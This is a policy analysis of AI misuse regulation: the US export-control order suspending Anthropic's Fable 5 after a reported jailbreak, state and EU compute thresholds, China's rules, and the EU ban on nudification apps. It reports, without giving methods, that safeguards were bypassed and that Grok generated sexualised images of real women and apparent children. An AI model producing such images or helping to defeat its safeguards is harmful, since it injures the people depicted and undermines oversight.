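The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could also help a foreign military. It usually sets these controls through published rules, but it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

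Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation seems a poor basis for restricting a law firm's staff in Canada.

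It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model as possible exports. Weights fit export law best, but Fable 5's weights never leave the servers, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers.

Export law could plausibly cover some of the models' outputs. It covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so code that Fable 5 wrote for a foreign hacker might count. But this would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

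The order is easy to justify if access itself is an export, but the department had long taken the opposite view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if the user received no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power, though they sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

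An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Lutnick withdrew it while the case was still pending. The department therefore did not give up the legal theory behind the order. If the department applied that theory generally, any American company that sells AI-based security tools to foreigners over the internet might need a licence.

### Two accounts of the same week

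Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so the government's case is known mostly from what officials said afterwards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown the government a serious jailbreak. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also claimed that the jailbreak had given access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

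A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first called to ask the company to remove the model within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

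Anthropic said a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had made a similar argument in an essay published earlier that month.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications get. That evaluation doesn't seem to be public. The public evidence, including the finding that even small models could reproduce the demonstrated exploit, supports Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was, but doesn't establish who refused what on the telephone.

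Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that the company had supplied the legal case against itself by presenting its product as a weapon.

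According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government also asked OpenAI in late June to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners. So officials were probably worried about hacking in general, even if bad relations with Anthropic made their response harsher.

### What the order could have prevented

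The order took effect within hours because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every server that ran the models. But it could have prevented very little misuse of the kind that Amazon reported, because other models, which the order didn't cover, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

A better argument for acting is that on June 12 officials couldn't be sure the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. If Amazon could find a minor bypass in three days, somebody else might have found a serious one. Switching the model off gave Anthropic time to train a new classifier and the government time to test it.

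This could justify a pause of a few days, but 18 days is harder to defend. Anthropic had checked by the evening of June 12 that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described, and government testers could have repeated that comparison quickly. The argument also doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards makes no difference to a model that already lacks some of them and is available only to vetted organisations.

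A shutdown blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio, a measure from Anderljung and Hazell, is 1, compared with 90 for the filter in the earlier example. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the misuse it stops would do more harm than the legitimate use does good. That could be true of a model whose hacking abilities anyone could unlock with a universal jailbreak, but it seems unlikely for Fable 5, whose known bypass was minor.

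*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is difficult to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. But rival models made the order less useful without making it harder to enforce, and the government could have kept the two models offline for as long as it was willing to accept the consequences.

### What lawful users lost

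Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most could return to Opus 4.8, which was good but not as good as Fable 5, so they lost some quality and any time they spent repairing automated work that depended on Fable 5.

Defenders lost more. Some US organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. If open-weight models are about five months behind at hacking, two weeks is nearly a tenth of the head start this gives defenders. The loss was probably smaller than that, because organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview seem to have kept access to it.

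The order also denied access to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including people who might have helped to fix the product. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers as high as 70%. The order must have affected a smaller share, because many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign.

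Graylin and Rosenwasser think the most lasting damage was to trust. Foreign governments and companies learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight, and competitors noticed. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 the next day as a model without borders. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

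None of these developers could have built a model in response to the order, so at most it changed the timing and marketing of their releases. Chinese open-weight models were also gaining users long before June. But if even a few customers moved from a monitored American model to one they run themselves, the order slightly reduced the share of AI use that anyone can monitor.

### Why the same order couldn't reach Kimi K3

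Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). If someone had found a dangerous new use for the model three days later, an order could have made hosts stop offering it but couldn't have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

The same would be true of an American open-weight model. The US government could order the developer not to publish it, but only before release, when the government would have to rely on predictions and laboratory tests instead of the kind of reports from public use that prompted the June order. A government that waits for such reports can act only on hosted models.

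In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the one US rule aimed directly at model weights. It controlled exports of weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but didn't try to stop publication. Weights that a developer had already published were exempt, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A company would have needed a licence to send its secret weights to a foreign partner, but might not have needed one to put them on a public website. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

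A law closing this gap would face a constitutional challenge, because publishing weights may count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

### Where export controls could still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious candidates come before a model is published, while a foreign developer still needs something from American companies.

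One is restricting access to chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of obtaining advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. Bills in Congress would tighten chip controls and their enforcement. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that China's models caught up during three years of such controls. The models might have caught up faster without the controls, which weakens this objection. A more moderate objection, published in Just Security, is that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. A delay of several months could still help limit misuse if defenders used it.

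American models are another possible chokepoint, because a foreign developer can train on their outputs. Kratsios also says Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced K3, so any such training must have come late in K3's development. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distill American models. Sanctions are much better targeted than the June order, which blocked every foreign customer to reach a few. But the government would first have to prove the allegation, probably from the American developer's records.

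China's government could act more directly by ordering Moonshot not to publish its weights. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Beijing's motives may have little to do with misuse, but a restriction that kept dangerous weights private would still help other countries.

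### Proposals to test and restrict Chinese models

A foreign developer's model also reaches most American users through a company that hosts it or builds it into a product. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes rules for those companies. It opposes a rushed ban, partly because a ban would look arbitrary without published evidence. Its plan starts with faster government testing. CAISI once tested a DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

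The government would then turn the results into standards on matters such as resistance to jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. The standards would be voluntary at first, although cloud customers might demand them and federal contracts could later require them. If a model failed, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting it. The department has used those powers against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and against a whole category of products, Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars.

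Much of this plan is meant to protect users from the model, for example from Chinese propaganda or insecure code. It would do less to protect the public from people who misuse the model. A criminal can run a downloaded model privately or through a foreign host, and an American host that stops offering these models can no longer monitor how they are used. A better way to reduce misuse would be to let American companies host these models on condition that they check requests and ban abusers.

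*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of every model, wherever it comes from. This avoids the charge of protectionism and would cover dangerous American models too. But a Chinese developer that only publishes weights has little reason to submit to an American test, so in practice the duty would again fall on hosts. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says people should use excellent open-source models. He has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

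### What became of the voluntary review

In late June, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared testing standard for the industry. In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

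The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, a developer would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs and limit its own employees' access. The Next Web reports that the tests and thresholds are classified.

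Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise prepare for them. There is much less apparent reason to keep the procedure secret. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft, but a small company can't tell whether its next model needs a review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

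The framework leaves out open models and states that it doesn't restrict them once they are public. The review can still help against their misuse. Closed models usually reach a dangerous capability first, so by testing them the government can learn what anyone may be able to download a few months later. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. But the government can't use the review to delay the release of an open model, and once the model is released, its capabilities can't be withdrawn.

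The review is less voluntary than it sounds for American companies with hosted models. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The executive order's promise not to create mandatory licensing doesn't rule out using those tools, because that promise means only that the order itself grants no licensing power. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

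In late September, six companies signed further voluntary commitments at the White House, including independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open-weight models had caused much of the summer's alarm, did not sign.

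## State laws and the EU AI Act: rules that apply above a size threshold

The June order bound one company through a private letter. Four public laws set rules in advance for every developer above a certain size: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Size mostly means the computing power used to train a model, because a developer knows that figure before anyone can test what the model can do.

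The three state laws are very similar. California's took effect first, in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York then brought its law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, and Illinois borrowed from both. All three define a "frontier" model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

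The EU AI Act has two size thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it matches the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU.

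| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²³; strictest duties over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Place | No explicit test | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Filing duty covers models developed, deployed or operated partly in Illinois | Model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based |
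| Main duty on misuse | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Same | Same, with a yearly outside audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Some paperwork waived, but only without systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
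| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

### What developers must do about misuse

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it chooses to apply then, and how it keeps unreleased weights from being stolen. Neither this law nor the other state laws forbid a release, prescribe a safeguard or require a company to ban anyone.

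New York came closest to going further. In 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have stopped large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits this clause.

The laws also cover only a small part of misuse. Under their definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Phishing, propaganda and sexual abuse imagery fall well outside this definition. The 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude Code probably does too, because people chose the targets and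 approved the major steps.

The definition leaves out information that people can find elsewhere, but sensibly makes an exception when the other source is itself a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. The jailbreak scoring system that Anthropic proposed in June would allow that excuse.

The EU's systemic-risk rules are the only ones of the four that directly require a developer to reduce misuse. The developer must test its model against attack, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

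It is less clear how much mitigation is enough. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission hasn't yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. Developers can follow the 2025 code of practice instead, but only a formal standard would give them a legal presumption that they comply.

### How a duty to publish might reduce misuse

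A published plan can change what a company does, because a large developer can be fined for breaking it. Before these laws, a company that had promised to delay a dangerous model could quietly release it anyway. A company can still weaken its plan, but in California it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company can avoid most of the risk of a fine by promising little in the first place.

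Large developers also have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and say how much outsiders were involved in them. This should help governments and customers compare companies. But the laws don't require companies to disclose their filters' error rates, and Anthropic left these out of its announcements about Fable 5.

The state laws will produce few incident reports about misuse, since a misuse incident generally counts only once a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. These reports could help other companies protect against similar incidents, but they are exempt from public records laws, and agencies are not required to warn other developers. Agencies may pass the reports to other parts of government and must publish anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

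California's deadline for reporting an incident starts on the day the developer discovers it. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore have nothing to report even after a disaster, because without logs it may never discover that somebody used its model.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor sees the developer's unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company and can't be paid according to the result. The audit checks whether the developer followed its own plan, so a company whose plan relies on a poor classifier could pass by running that classifier exactly as described.

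The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, also protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. These protections may matter more than the published documents, since an employee can reveal what a company chose to leave out.

### Which developers the laws reach

Four kinds of developer show where the thresholds make a difference.

| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act |
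|---|---|---|
| Large US company with a model above 10²⁶ | All duties | All duties |
| Large Chinese developer that publishes weights | All duties if it passes both the compute and revenue tests | All duties if its model is above 10²⁵ |
| Start-up with a model of 10²⁴ | None | Documentation and copyright duties, fewer if the model is open source |
| Firm that alters someone else's model | Probably none | Usually none |

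An American company is easy to regulate because its staff, customers and bank accounts are within reach of every regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because a developer of a leading model will offer it in those states as well as everywhere else. The EU has also begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected Europe and what they had changed in response.

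The Commission will need more staff to do much more than ask questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used.

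On paper, these laws also cover the Chinese developer, because publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under the state laws and as placing it on the market under the EU's. An arm of a giant such as Alibaba would easily exceed the revenue threshold. A specialist such as Moonshot might not, partly because it gives its best models away and other companies earn much of the money from hosting them. The revenue threshold therefore favours developers that release their weights, whose models are the hardest to control after release.

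A state attorney general can sue a developer that ignores the rules, but may be unable to collect if the company has no assets in the United States. The penalty for not filing the disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford. The states also can't make an American host comply in the developer's place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

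The EU has more options. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source, and the Commission can restrict the model's availability there. A restriction could stop European companies from offering the model, but wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. For open-weight models, the EU's most useful power is therefore to evaluate them before release, if the developer cooperates.

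The state laws don't apply to the start-up. The EU counts it as a general-purpose provider, but its duties at that level cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, which do little to prevent misuse. If a different start-up, with billions from investors and no sales, trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws require it to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but their fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The original RAISE Act would have treated such a company as large once it had spent $100 million on computing, according to JD Supra. New York's amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue.

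The biggest gap is firms that modify other developers' models. Under the EU's guidelines, such a firm normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

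Dangerous changes to a model need far less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens would then take at most 1.4×10²¹ operations, about 2,500 times less than the EU's figure. O'Brien and colleagues used that much text when they tried to restore missing biology knowledge, and removing refusals can take much less.

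The one-third rule is only an indication. The legal test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a firm becomes responsible by removing a model's safeguards, even if the work took little compute. The firm would then have to meet all the systemic-risk duties that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, apply after a very large modification. But the Commission's guidelines are designed not to cover most modifications, and someone who publishes an altered model anonymously would be hard to find.

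The state laws are less explicit. They count the original training run towards a model's total, so a lightly altered frontier model still counts as one. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a firm that adds a few hours of training to somebody else's model presumably isn't one. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, so the firm's status there is less certain.

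### When a capability falls below the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers less of a given danger each year, because training gets more efficient. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that this requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes

10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ

operations. If *r* is 3, the capability needs about 1.1×10²⁵ operations in two years, which is just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and 3.7×10²⁴ in three, which is well below it. The state laws stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately, since it starts at their threshold.

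Threefold is somewhat faster than the average of about 2.5-fold implied by the older estimate for 2012 to 2023, but much slower than Epoch AI's current best guess of tenfold. The table also includes the two ends of Epoch's range.

| Yearly fall | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 3 years | Time until below 10²⁵ | Time until below 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5×10²⁵ | 1.3×10²⁵ | 3.3 years | 10 years |
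| 3-fold | 1.1×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²⁴ | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 4×10²² | 8×10²⁰ | 7 months | 21 months |

The EU's strictest rules would cover new models with this capability for about a year if the number of operations it requires falls at the best-guess rate. At the same rate, a capability that needs 5×10²⁶ operations today would stay above the state threshold for about eight months. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, that period would be about a year and a half.

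These times are averages, and small developers may not benefit fully from the newest methods. The laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't leave a long final stage of training out of the total.

Two other techniques make the thresholds easier to avoid. A model can often do better if it uses more computing power while answering, and none of the thresholds counts that. Distillation is a larger problem, because the total for a model trained on another model's outputs doesn't include the computing used to train that other model. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own training cost more than $5 million. The amended version dropped that clause, which seems a mistake given how often developers now train on their rivals' outputs.

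California's legislature knew that its law would miss some of this. It wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but that their models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and the state may then need another law. That risk may already be close, because open-weight models are about five months behind the frontier at hacking.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

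Over time, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold gain dangerous capabilities, while growing budgets push more models above it. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. A regulator with 36 evaluators could end up examining many large but mediocre models.

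Governments could raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Experts and EU governments have asked the Commission to update it, and the law requires an adjustment when technology makes one necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, although Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission hadn't committed to a change. In California, the technology department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions so that they still describe the frontier, but only the legislature can change them.

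Like any relative rule, a rising threshold stops covering older capabilities. To keep covering a fixed capability, a threshold would have to fall every year. If it fell threefold each year, the states' threshold of 10²⁶ would be about 3.7×10²⁴ by the end of 2029, and the rules would then bind many more companies, most of them small. Lowering the threshold would catch more misuse but make the rules harder to enforce.

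The EU tries to soften this conflict by treating its compute threshold only as a presumption. A developer whose model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. Designation could, in principle, catch a small distilled model with dangerous skills.

The EU's legal test is whether a model matches *the most advanced models*, so the rule is relative even though it includes a fixed size threshold. A 2028 model that can do everything Mythos 5 could do in 2026 might be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software, yet fall outside the rule because the leading models will have improved. The Commission could interpret the test broadly enough to cover such a model, though a developer might challenge that in court.

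A better test for misuse would be what a model can do, such as take over a defended network without help. The rules would then still cover a dangerous capability however cheap it became to develop. But a developer wouldn't know whether the rules applied until it had trained and tested the model, and somebody would have to test thousands of models that turned out to be harmless. California's law directs its technology department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can check. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training but only moderately easy for outsiders to check.

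The two tests could be combined by giving a quick standard test to every model above a low compute threshold and requiring safeguards based on the result. A small developer would have to do some testing, but it would face the full set of duties only if its model was dangerous. A rule can also forbid a particular use regardless of the model, as the EU's ban on nudification apps does.

### What compliance costs, and who is exempt

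Good estimates of the cost of these rules are scarce. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants. Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models later, so those figures are little help in estimating the cost of testing whether a large model helps with weapons.

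New York and Illinois divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, so each developer pays less as more companies qualify. Large developers covered by the Illinois law will also pay for their own audits.

Most of the cost of compliance is probably staff. If compliance took, for example, ten people who cost $300,000 each, the $3 million total would be 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 60% for one that earns $5 million. Writing a plan or preparing for an audit takes about the same work at either company, so a rule without exemptions would favour the largest developers, which already employ people to do it.

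This is a strong argument for sparing small developers paperwork, particularly when their models are far behind the frontier, and it also supports New York's exemption for universities doing academic research. It is a weaker argument for exempting small developers from safeguards, because the number of people a model could help someone hurt doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Someone looking for an unprotected model to misuse may well find it at a small company.

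The EU's rules for open-source developers are more consistent than its rules for small ones. It waives some documentation duties for open-source models because outsiders can already inspect them through their published weights, and because they help research. The European Commission's *Article 53* excludes models with systemic risk from this exception. That seems right, since openness replaces some of the paperwork about how a model works but does nothing to stop people misusing it.

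The state penalties may be too small to make the largest companies comply when it is against their interests. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. New York originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine rises with company size and reaches €300 million at a turnover of €10 billion, which gives the Commission much more leverage over a company that might prefer paying a fine to complying. Bad publicity may still make a small state fine effective, because journalists, customers and anybody suing the company could use a finding that it broke its own safety plan.

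### China's registration rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no size threshold and apply to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

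The measures deal with misuse much more directly than the American laws. A company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must respond, for example by restricting or closing the account, and must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Unlike the four Western laws, a 2024 technical standard sets numerical targets for refusals. In tests before launch, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

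Much of what a Chinese model has to refuse is political, however, and the records used to identify fraudsters can also be used to identify dissidents. A model could score very well on these tests and still write exploits for anyone who asked.

The Chinese measures bind whoever runs the service, even if another company trained the model. A Chinese company that hosts another developer's open-weight model for the public is therefore responsible for what its users do with it, while an American company doing the same has no duties under the state laws. Regulating the host is sensible for open-weight models because the host is often the only company able to monitor users.

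But the measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, and they don't cover people who run a downloaded copy for themselves. Moonshot has to follow the measures when it runs Kimi for the Chinese public, but they don't require it to limit what a hacker abroad can do with the weights it publishes.

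## The EU ban on nudification apps: regulating a use instead of a model

Small developers can enable some kinds of misuse with existing models. A nudification app, for example, takes an ordinary photo of a clothed person and returns a realistic picture of them naked. Laws that cover only models or companies above a certain size don't affect these apps. An EU ban on them began to apply on December 2, 2026, regardless of the size of the model or the company. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

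The apps are easy to use. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that ask only for an email address and provide the first few pictures for free. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, reports that 99% of the victims are women and girls.

### How the apps are built

Operators of nudification sites can build a website that uses another company's image model and charge for the results, without training one themselves. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that at least two popular sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

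Image models can also take relatively little computing to train. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at the chips' top speed, that is about 1.7×10²³ operations, roughly 1/60 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/600 of the threshold in the three state laws. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of models that have nothing to do with nude images.

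The same kind of model also produces much of the child sexual abuse material made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but video generators also improved a lot that year.

### What happened with Grok

A large company can choose weak safeguards too. Elon Musk's company xAI built its chatbot, Grok, into the social network X. In August 2025 xAI began offering a "spicy" setting for adult content, so it had chosen looser limits on sexual material. In late December xAI added picture editing, and users began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photos. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of such images, which people made and shared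 on X.

From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The total includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers didn't check which images came from photos of real people, so the number of non-consensual images was probably lower.

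X blamed its users for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. In January it limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, and within a week it said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters could still get such edits later that month. X added the restriction within three weeks of launch, so it could presumably have added it beforehand. OpenAI and Google already blocked requests to undress people, although researchers have found ways around their filters.

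Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. European regulators opened investigations under privacy law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms. The EU can order a platform to change such a feature or switch it off, as the law professor Guido Noto La Diega explains in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*.

But existing EU law dealt with these images only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who co-led work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap and used a pending revision of the AI Act to fill it. Parliament and the EU governments agreed on the text in May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

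### What the ban prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing.

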